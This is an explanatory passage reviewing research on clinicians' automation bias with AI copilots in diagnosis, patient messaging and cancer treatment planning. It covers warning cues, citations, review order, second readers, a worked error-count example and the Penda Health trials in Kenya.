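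These results do not show how the junior residents would have done alone. The sensible estimates may have helped them, so part of the 32-point drop may reflect the loss of that help. On a scale of one to five, the junior residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of three, compared with four for the sensible ones, so they seem to have had some doubts and often followed the wrong estimates anyway. The senior residents gave the wrong estimates a median of one.

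Surprisingly, senior residents in this study resisted bad advice better than very experienced radiologists had in 2023, perhaps because the tasks differed. The residents read reports that already described the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret images. The wrong risk estimates were also far off, by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents did not first see a run of correct answers that could have built trust.

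Doctors trained to use AI can still accept its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with ordinary reference material. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, while the other half received the unmodified recommendations.

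Three reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 73.3% with the flawed recommendations and 84.9% with the unmodified ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with the flawed recommendations and 90.5% with the unmodified ones.

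These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors reduced performance only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points after adjustment. The physicians could also ignore the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them consulted it. The effect on those who read the bad advice was therefore probably larger still.

Both groups had a model, so the trial measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, but cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without a model. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without removing the problem. A later trial with ChatGPT-5.1 also planted errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that warning cues raised scores by 7.6 points, so newer models have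 not eliminated the problem.

### Choosing a treatment for myeloma

The experiment closest to cancer treatment tested a prediction model, not a language model. For *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), Hussain, Lam and colleagues recruited 32 physicians in early 2023. Half were internal medicine residents, and the rest were blood cancer and oncology specialists, most still in training. The physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

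The physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, which always favored red, and made a choice. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient and chose again. Finally, they read how developers had validated the model and whether its training data had included similar patients, and chose a third time.

In one scenario, the patient would not have qualified for the trial, and the model predicted no survival benefit from the red treatment. After seeing the prediction, 23 of the 32 physicians (72%) switched to the blue one. They then learned that the model's training data had not included patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three physicians (9.4%) changed their choice again. Across the study, physicians rated the model's reliability but could not describe the validation they had just read about.

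This looks like anchoring, since a warning about the prediction did little to undo its effect. But neither the trial nor the model applied to this patient, so blue was not necessarily wrong. In a similar scenario, where the model also predicted worse side effects with blue, nine physicians changed their choice after the same warning. The experiment shows that physicians will act on a prediction before they know whether it applies to their patient, but it does not measure how often they choose the wrong treatment.

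The order of information also matters in Alder's draft. If the copilot recommends surgery at the top and mentions at the bottom that it found no second HER2 result, the surgeon may settle on surgery before reading the caveat.

### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use language models to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages. Reviewing these drafts is more like reviewing a copilot's plan than answering test questions is, because the clinician edits a complete draft and takes responsibility for it.

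In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered messages from invented cancer patients, first by writing their own replies and then by editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologists judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one more (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it.

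The edited replies stayed close to the drafts. The drafts averaged 169 words, the edited replies 160, and the replies oncologists wrote themselves 34. The mix of content in the edited replies did not differ significantly from that in the drafts, but it differed clearly from that in the oncologists' own replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' replies and were less likely to tell the patient to come in. If Alder develops a fever during chemotherapy, the right reply may be one sentence telling her to go to the hospital now. A longer reply about rest and fluids could be dangerous even if everything in it were accurate.

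Agreement among the oncologists also rose from 0.10 to 0.52 when they edited drafts, on a scale where zero is the level expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Greater consistency may be good for patients, but two doctors who start from the same draft can also agree because both kept its mistake. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the harmful drafts still contained the dangerous advice after editing, or how many the oncologists would have sent unchanged.

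In a primary care study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one doctor addressed all four. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

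If the doctors missed the errors in about 67% of the faulty drafts and sent 35% to 45% untouched, they must have edited roughly another quarter and left the error in. Measuring the quality of review by the edit rate would count those edits as careful checking. Ninety percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe.

Doctors seem to use drafts more cautiously in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of them simulations. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. They may have been more careful with real patients, or the drafts may have been bad enough to keep them alert. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations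 that found drafts often missed the clinical context, which fits the second explanation.

As drafts improve and need fewer changes, clinicians may stop reading them closely, and the remaining errors could then be more likely to reach patients. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital record company Epic averaged 2.95 out of five for quality, and those from a newer system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39. The clinicians also expected the Gemini drafts to need much less editing. Cao and colleagues did not establish whether the drafts were safe.

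### Evidence that clinicians keep their own judgment

*For the record*, an overview of AI-written clinical notes, cites more encouraging research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those reviewers probably had an advantage over a surgeon reading a summary of Alder's outside records, because a doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should contain.

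The largest trial to look for automation bias in real consultations found no sign of it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned two-thirds of the patients to talk to a chatbot before seeing the specialist. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it without staff support and 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it.

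The researchers then tested whether the doctors' notes differed when the patient had used the chatbot. A classifier, a program that tried to identify those patients' notes, did little better than guessing. The researchers also found no significant differences in the notes on history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment. Tao and colleagues consider this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot had written.

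However, the doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on the report, and they saw it on the patient's phone because the researchers wanted to prevent direct copying into the notes. A copilot usually puts its draft where the clinician can accept it with a click.

A second reason for caution is that the reports substantially agreed with the doctors' notes in about two-thirds of cases and disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7%; the rest of the notes were blank. If the chatbot mostly suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, following it will hardly change the notes. Dependence would show up in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, but the trial did not examine these separately. Of the 72 doctors who found the tool useful for decisions, 63 valued its diagnostic suggestions, so at least some were probably taking its advice into account.

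The trial is still good evidence that specialists do not automatically follow a language model's report in a consultation. They talked to each patient after reading the report, so they could notice when it did not fit. A clinician who approves a drafted workup from the record alone cannot check it against a conversation with the patient.

### When errors are rare

In the trial of AI-trained physicians and the breast imaging simulation, about half the advice was wrong, either in the flawed condition or across the whole study. No hospital would keep using a copilot that was wrong that often. Such experiments may therefore exaggerate the danger, depending on what one wants to estimate.

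Studies that include a higher share of wrong drafts than clinicians see in practice exaggerate how many errors get through per 100 drafts. Suppose clinicians accept 35% of wrong drafts. If half of the 100 drafts are wrong, 17.5 errors get through on average, compared with 1.75 if 5% are wrong.

As a copilot makes fewer errors, clinicians could become more likely to accept a wrong draft. Someone who has caught two absurd suggestions in six cases will read the next one with suspicion, as the senior radiology residents appear to have done, but a clinician who has signed 40 good drafts in a row has learned to expect another. If the acceptance rate for wrong drafts rose from 35% to 60% as a result, a copilot with 5% wrong drafts would let through three errors per 100 drafts instead of 1.75. Clinicians may also learn months later, or never, that they approved a wrong draft, so they have little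 chance to adjust their trust.

Other features of the experiments could make doctors look worse than they are. The cases are invented, so a mistake hurts nobody, and the participants cannot examine the patient or call the lab. In Alder's care, a nurse or pharmacist might notice the missing HER2 result even if the surgeon does not. This protection is weaker if they all work from the same summary.

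Doctors still miss errors that occur at more realistic rates. CORA was wrong in one decision in eight, and in those cases physicians abandoned about a third of their correct answers. In the message study, four of 18 drafts were faulty, and the doctors missed most of them. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of machines that interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

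These studies differ too much in task and design to show how acceptance changes as errors become rarer. To find out, researchers would have to give similar clinicians the same wrong drafts mixed with different numbers of correct ones. The test would need to include very low error rates, since the physician in the UCSF study made valid corrections to only 1.3% of the extracted facts.

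## Which changes to the review help clinicians catch errors

Hospitals can change how clinicians review drafts without changing the model that writes them. A copilot can show its sources, warn about doubtful drafts, or hold a draft back until the clinician has chosen a plan. Such a change helps if clinicians reject more wrong drafts without rejecting more correct ones. Few trials have measured this, though several have measured how much clinicians trust the software, which can rise while error detection stays the same or gets worse.

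### Sources and claim-by-claim checks

A claim-by-claim fact-check would show Alder's oncologist the draft plan as single statements, each linked to the guideline passage behind it. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) tested this display in a randomized trial with 356 clinicians, who gave 7,476 ratings of trust in cancer treatment recommendations. The share expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings, was 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for older ways of explaining an answer.

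This is a large effect on trust, but the headline figures do not separate trust in right recommendations from trust in wrong ones, so they cannot show whether the display is harmless or dangerous. Suppose a clinician sees 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and trusts 27% of each kind, or about 24 right and three wrong. If the fact-checks raise trust to 67% for both kinds, the clinician trusts about 60 right recommendations and seven wrong ones, and is no better at telling them apart. A clinician who trusted 73% of the right recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones would also trust about 67% overall, but would trust only one wrong recommendation.

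*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) describes a smaller trial in urological cancer. Over ten rounds of cases, 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves passages and shows a preview of the source text with each answer. They rated UroBot higher for correct recommendations (73% against 50%) and for sources they could verify (84% against 35%). Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were out of date or did not exist, and 83% gave no specific section.

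The urologists also trusted UroBot more, and they were probably right to, since they judged its recommendations to be better. But the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they displayed sources, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the display. Its main outcomes were ratings and preferences, which do not show how often a urologist would have accepted a wrong recommendation.

A citation can increase clinicians' trust in a draft without helping them catch its errors, because a link to a real guideline passage is reassuring whether or not the passage fits the patient. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians resisted wrong answers far less often when a citation seemed to support them. However, *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper about displaying evidence for AI answers, cites an experiment in which verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on wrong answers. These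 findings are compatible because a source helps clinicians reject a wrong answer it plainly fails to support, but can make the answer more convincing when it is merely relevant.

Previews save the clinician from searching a long PDF, but if a draft has 20 claims and the oncologist spends 15 seconds on the passage for each, the review still takes five minutes. The oncologist spends none of that time on Alder's own record unless the display links to it too.

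### Step-by-step explanations

A copilot can also show the reasoning that led to its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or to see GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

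| What the radiologists saw | Model's diagnosis correct | Wrong diagnosis followed, when the explanation was also wrong | Gain in accuracy over working without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 80.0% for the first | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% | 12.2 points |

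Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. But when the advice was wrong, radiologists followed it about as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain came from better advice, since the model was right more often when it had to reason step by step. When the researchers compared only cases in which the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. That comparison left out many cases in which the format could have mattered, and an adjusted analysis of all the cases still favored step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning probably makes a model more useful overall, but this trial is weak evidence that it makes errors easier to catch.

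The list of five diagnoses did badly. Some of the gap may come from the cases, because the model made different mistakes in each format. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. If so, a long, tidy workup list could make it harder for Alder's oncologist to notice that the heart scan is missing.

Showing the tools a model used also raises trust. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed 315 cases, mostly of the kind found in medical exams. One version of OpenAI's o3 could search guidelines and run calculators in view of the physician. In one case, it first proposed adenosine for a racing heart, then looked up the drug's risks in asthma and switched to verapamil. The physicians preferred this version's reasoning in 84.1% of all cases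 and 89.6% of those about treatment.

The physicians ranked some of the AI's wrong answers first, which Yan and colleagues count as over-reliance. But the physicians had to rank three answers, so one came first even if all three were wrong. A better test would let them reject every answer. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

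### Warning cues

A warning cue marks the drafts that clinicians should be more suspicious of. The best evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues: a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a colored signal for each case.

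The trial's registration sets out how the signal works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software takes the average:

> Average confidence = (Claude's rating + Gemini's rating + GPT-5.1's rating) ÷ 3

The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is from the model family that wrote the advice, so only the other two come from other companies.

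Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is more direct evidence than a trust rating, because half the advice was wrong and reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The benefit could be small or substantial. Because the physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped.

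Averaging can hide a useful disagreement. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Two models rate a wrong draft at 100%, and a third detects the error and rates it at 75%. The average is 91.7%, so the signal is orange. The third rating would have to fall below 70% to turn it red. Showing the lowest rating and the reason for it would keep the disagreement visible, but would also cause more false alarms.

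The signal fails completely when all three models make the same error. If each model misses 20% of wrong drafts, all three will miss 0.8% of them if their misses are independent, and 20% if they always miss the same drafts. Real models probably fall in between. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* tested nine models and found weaknesses they had in common. The oncologists who checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with every "incorrect" in it.

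Shared input is a more serious problem than shared training. The trial's planted errors were in the advice, and the case description was sound, so a rating model could check the advice against correct facts. In Alder's case, the error could be in the summary. If it lists her as HER2-negative, three models that read only the summary may all rate starting with surgery as a good plan. They may also fail to notice missing information. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that models stayed highly confident when the researchers made cases ambiguous or removed the correct answer from the options. A rating model therefore needs the original record, including the pathology report that gives her HER2 result as "2+".

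A clinician can read a color in a second, but checking a false alarm takes much longer. For example, a signal that turned red for 80% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones would flag 45 of 100 drafts if half were wrong, as in the trial, and 40 of those 45 would be wrong. If only five of the 100 were wrong, it would flag about 14, of which four would be wrong. At ten minutes per flag, the clinician would check for more than two hours to find at most four errors. That may be worth the time in cancer treatment, but people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

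### Draft first or second opinion

Most copilots show the draft first. A hospital could instead ask the clinician to decide alone and then show the draft as a second opinion, which should prevent anchoring on it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sequences with 70 American doctors, nearly all of them internists. The doctors had an hour for up to six written diagnostic cases and used a version of GPT-4 that could compare its answers with theirs and comment on the differences.

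The doctors averaged 85% when they saw the model's answer before giving their own and 82% when they saw it afterward. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, the group that saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Doctors scored 75% with only conventional resources, but that baseline came from the first answers of the group that saw the model's answer second, so part of that group's improvement may come from reviewing the case again.

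These results do not show which order catches more errors, though they seem to favor showing the draft first. The model alone scored 87%, at least as high as either group, so doctors could raise their scores just by deferring to it. The researchers planted no errors and did not report how often doctors resisted wrong advice in each order. In the second-opinion group, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In 11 of those 12, it fell by one point out of four.

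The second-opinion order records what the clinician would have done alone, so a hospital that wants to monitor its reviews can calculate the adoption and resistance rates for cases where it later establishes the right answer.

In the trial, the model tended to repeat doctors' answers when they pasted them into the system before it gave its own, even though it was instructed to analyze the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's answer 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. A doctor may mistake this repetition for independent confirmation.

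In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the clinician's notes left out the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models with more reasoning generally did better, and telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of the lost accuracy.

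A simpler fix is to have the copilot write its draft before it sees the clinician's decision, and to hide the draft until the clinician has decided. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* used this order at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. Two small models, running on an ordinary laptop, drafted recommendations for 17 patients before the tumor board met. The board discussed each patient as usual and saw the drafts only after it had decided. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change its decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

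The board changed one of its 17 recommendations (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%) after one of the models flagged an incidental CT finding that nobody had followed up. The model could catch this omission because it worked separately from the board.

The drafts would have been risky as a starting point. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of one model and 17% of their ratings of the other. For five patients, one model required a PET-CT before recommending a treatment. A board that has already agreed on a plan can dismiss such suggestions quickly, though it may also be reluctant to reopen a decision when the model is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came early, but barely did so once doctors had formed a hypothesis. The Mainz study had only 17 patients, too few to show how often it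 helps for a board to agree on a plan before seeing the draft. Its researchers estimate that a proper test would need 240.

Preparing each case took about 15 minutes, most of which the hospital already spends on checking submissions, and discussing the drafts took a few minutes more. If the discussion took three minutes per case, the board's 11 members would together have spent about nine hours of specialists' time to find one overlooked result. One doctor could look for the same kind of gap before the meeting in far less time.

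For a single clinician, the trial by Everett and colleagues found little difference in time, with an average of 688 seconds per case when the doctor went first and 631 when the model did. Other trials have not established that working with a model saves time either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. But a treatment plan takes longer to write than a list of diagnoses, and a surgeon who writes a full plan before opening the draft loses most of the time the copilot was supposed to save. It would be quicker for the surgeon to record only Alder's stage, the aim of treatment and the first step, but nobody appears to have tested this.

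### Confirming the facts behind the draft

A clinician can also review the facts a copilot has extracted before the copilot turns them into a plan. This would be the best chance to catch the stage IV error in Alder's imagined case. Her oncologist would see "cancer in mediastinal nodes: yes" next to a line from the CT report that mentions sarcoidosis, with no persuasive treatment plan below it.

Some evidence for this comes from software that matches patients with clinical trials. *Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence System for Cancer Clinical Trial Eligibility Screening*, a 2021 study of patients with breast cancer, reports that an older system was right 87.6% of the time on its own and 90.6% after research staff had checked the extracted facts. The check removed about a quarter of the errors. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites another study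 in which manual feedback raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%. Both studies measured accuracy in judging trial eligibility, so the effect on treatment plans could be larger or smaller.

TrialTriage saves time by emailing the investigator only when a fact is missing or unclear. Its developers tested it on invented cases. The same approach would suit Alder's missing HER2 result, but it would not catch the misread CT report, because the software would not flag a sentence that its model had confidently misread. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes trial-matching software that traces its claims to the patient's chart and lists what remains unresolved. Clinicians rated it higher than two other systems, but the ratings again measured the quality of the explanation, not the errors caught.

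Checking every fact is either slow or superficial. The physician in the UCSF study spent only about 3.5 seconds on each fact. A copilot could shorten the list by changing one fact at a time, redrafting the plan, and keeping only the facts that alter it. Alder's exact age could be left off if her plan is the same at 54 and 56, but her HER2 status would go to the top if changing it changes the plan.

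Required confirmation would make this check compulsory for the most dangerous items. Before Alder's surgeon could sign, the software might ask for the HER2 result and the report date, and reject "2+" as a final answer. Typing a result takes more attention than ticking a box, and might add a minute or two for three or four items. The idea is sensible, but no published trial appears to have tested whether it catches errors in drafted cancer plans. Clinicians might also copy the value from the draft, and then the confirmation would add nothing.

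The closest evidence is on a filter that works without the clinician. Lopez and colleagues gave models notes that contained harmful next steps and ran each case 20 times. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that could have caused a death. When the researchers kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs, the share fell to 5.3%. The filter uses computing time instead of a doctor's time, but it could also remove a useful step that a model proposes only occasionally, and it cannot remove a mistake that a model makes every time.

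### A second reader

Medicine already relies on second readers for difficult decisions. Bokov and colleagues cite reviews showing that second opinions and tumor boards often change a patient's treatment. They also note that it is not always possible to tell which opinion was more accurate, so frequent changes do not prove that second readers catch errors.

A second clinician helps less if both start from the same draft. In the simulation with 20 primary care doctors, each doctor missed about two-thirds of the faulty replies on average. If two of those doctors had reviewed each reply separately, more than 40% of the faulty ones would still have gotten past both. They could miss even more if the second doctor knew that the first had approved the reply. A second clinician would probably catch more errors by writing down Alder's stage and HER2 status from her record before seeing the draft.

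Software can do some of this work faster. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports that a language model extracted facts from charts in less than a tenth of the time people needed, and found one outcome that the human reviewers had missed. This is only one example, but it resembles the overlooked CT result in Mainz. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes software used in Penda Health's clinics in Kenya that checks clinicians' own entries and raises color-coded alerts. Using several models as readers brings back the problem of shared errors, and Bokov and colleagues cite work in which pressure to agree led a group of models to abandon a correct minority view. Showing the clinician each model's objections separately is safer than showing a consensus.

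A full second review by a clinician would roughly double the review time, adding about seven minutes to each breast cancer case at the UCSF physician's pace. Reviewing a random tenth of the signed drafts would add less than one minute per case on average. It would directly protect few patients outside the sample, but it would let the hospital estimate how many errors its first reviewers miss.

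## Whether errors fall overall, and which ones are hidden

A copilot reduces errors overall if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces. This depends on how often the clinician and the draft are wrong, how often they are both wrong about the same patient, and how often the clinician follows the draft. Nobody appears to have measured all of these rates for cancer treatment plans. A worked example with invented error counts can still show which of them matter most, and which errors a hospital will struggle to find afterward.

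### Counting the errors

Take 1,000 decisions, such as whether Ruth Alder should start with surgery or with drugs. A clinician working alone gets 200 of them wrong. The copilot's drafts are wrong in 80, and in 40 of those the clinician would have been wrong too. That leaves 160 decisions where only the clinician is wrong and 40 where only the draft is wrong. The number of errors with the copilot is then:

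> Aided errors = (clinician wrong, draft right) × (1 − adoption rate) + (clinician right, draft wrong) × (1 − resistance rate) + both wrong

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the adoption rate was 0.643 and the resistance rate was 0.646. At those rates, the clinician makes about 111 errors instead of 200 (160 × 0.357 + 40 × 0.354 + 40).

When the physicians in that experiment thought a citation supported the answer, they adopted good advice more often (0.77) but resisted bad advice much less often (0.35). The table applies both pairs of rates to this clinician and to an expert who makes only 50 errors without the draft, 20 of which are also in the draft.

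| | Errors alone | Own errors left uncorrected | New errors from the draft | Both wrong | Total with copilot | Errors that match the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician, average rates | 200 | 57 | 14 | 40 | 111 | 54 |
| Clinician, persuasive citations | 200 | 37 | 26 | 40 | 103 | 66 |
| Expert, average rates | 50 | 11 | 21 | 20 | 52 | 41 |
| Expert, persuasive citations | 50 | 7 | 39 | 20 | 66 | 59 |

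The first clinician gains a lot because the copilot could correct 160 mistakes and spoil only 40 correct decisions. For the expert, those numbers are 30 and 60, so the copilot does slightly more harm than good, and persuasive citations make the result worse. If a better copilot's drafts had only 30 errors, 15 of them shared with the expert, the expert's total would fall to about 33 errors at the average rates.

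### Errors that match the draft

Some of the remaining errors are much easier to find than others. At the average rates, the first clinician departs from the draft in about 83 decisions and is wrong in 57 of them. A hospital could find those 57 errors by having a second doctor review every plan that differs from its draft. The other 54 errors are among about 917 plans in which the clinician and the copilot agree, and nothing distinguishes the wrong plans from the correct ones.

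Agreement between documents also discourages later checks. If the same misread HER2 status appears in Alder's summary, the draft and the signed plan, a pharmacist may think three independent sources confirm it.

This can cancel out an apparent improvement. Suppose colleagues later catch half of the errors in plans that depart from the draft, but only a tenth of those in plans that match it. With persuasive citations, the first clinician makes eight fewer errors than at the average rates, but about 78 reach patients, compared with 77. If colleagues also catch half of the errors that clinicians make without a copilot, 100 of the first clinician's 200 would have reached patients. The copilot still helps this clinician, but by less than the drop in total errors implies. For the expert, errors reaching patients rise from 25 without the copilot to about 42 with it at the average rates, even though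 the total barely changes. The catch rates are invented, but total errors will make the copilot look better than it is whenever colleagues are less likely to question a plan that matches the draft.

### How far to trust the example

The formula treats every decision as either right or wrong and every error as equally serious. It also assumes that when the clinician and the draft are both wrong, the clinician ends up with the draft's answer, and that when both are right, nothing changes. The last assumption is slightly too favorable to the copilot. In the dermatology experiment, physicians abandoned six of the 473 answers that they and the software both had right. At that rate, the copilot would add about ten errors per 1,000 decisions for either clinician, and the expert would clearly make more errors with it than without it.

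The reliance rates are also uncertain. The expert makes about 42 errors if both average rates are at the favorable ends of their confidence intervals, and about 62 if both are at the unfavorable ends. The first, weaker clinician makes between 94 and 129, well below 200. The weaker clinician's gain is therefore fairly robust, while the expert could gain or lose. The figures for persuasive citations are even less certain, because the resistance rate of 0.35 comes from only 23 decisions and the example assumes that every draft had a convincing source.

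The first clinician's total also depends on how many of the draft's errors the clinician would have made anyway. If the two erred independently, they would share 16 errors, and the total would be about 104, with 39 matching the draft. If the clinician would have made all 80 of the draft's errors, the total would be 123, with 80 matching. More overlap than independence implies is likely, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the dermatology experiment, physicians were initially wrong on 48% of the questions that the software got wrong and 27% of the rest.

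An experiment on liver cancer supports the idea that less experienced doctors gain more from AI. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), physicians chose treatments with and without a model that showed its reasoning. With the model, residents' first choice was right in 73.0% of cases, which matched or beat more experienced colleagues. Attending physicians, who had finished their training, scored about the same with and without it, although they were right only about two-thirds of the time and had much room to improve. Perhaps they ignored good advice, or the model caused about as many errors as it corrected.

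### The Penda studies in Kenya

The largest field study of errors comes from Penda Health, the Kenyan primary care network whose copilot checks clinicians' own plans instead of drafting them. The software runs on GPT-4o and shows a green mark if it detects no problems, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In visits where the software raised a red alert, or would have, the reductions were 31% and 18%. OpenAI supplied the model, helped fund the study and took part in the analysis.

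OpenAI estimates that, in nearly half a million visits a year, the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 and treatment errors in 29,000. Together with the percentage reductions, this implies that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in more than a quarter of visits and a treatment error in more than 40%. Like the first clinician in the worked example, they made many mistakes that a copilot could correct. A tumor board of specialists may be closer to the expert in that example.

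In the first month, clinicians often ignored the alerts. They left 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red alert, about the same as the group that could not see the alerts. Penda then had respected colleagues explain the tool, tracked how individuals used it and coached those who needed help. Without that work, a good model might have made little difference. Afterwards, the unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

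Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a more rigorous follow-up trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the same network to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients analyzed in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of the 4,654 in the group without the tool (2.0%).

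After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

Better plans may not have changed the outcome much because most of these patients recover anyway. Only 2% had failures, and two weeks is a short time to detect an improvement. The trial also began within a week of the earlier study's end, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool. In cancer care, a wrong treatment is more likely to cause harm, but the harm may take years to appear. A trial would need many more patients or much longer follow-up to detect it.

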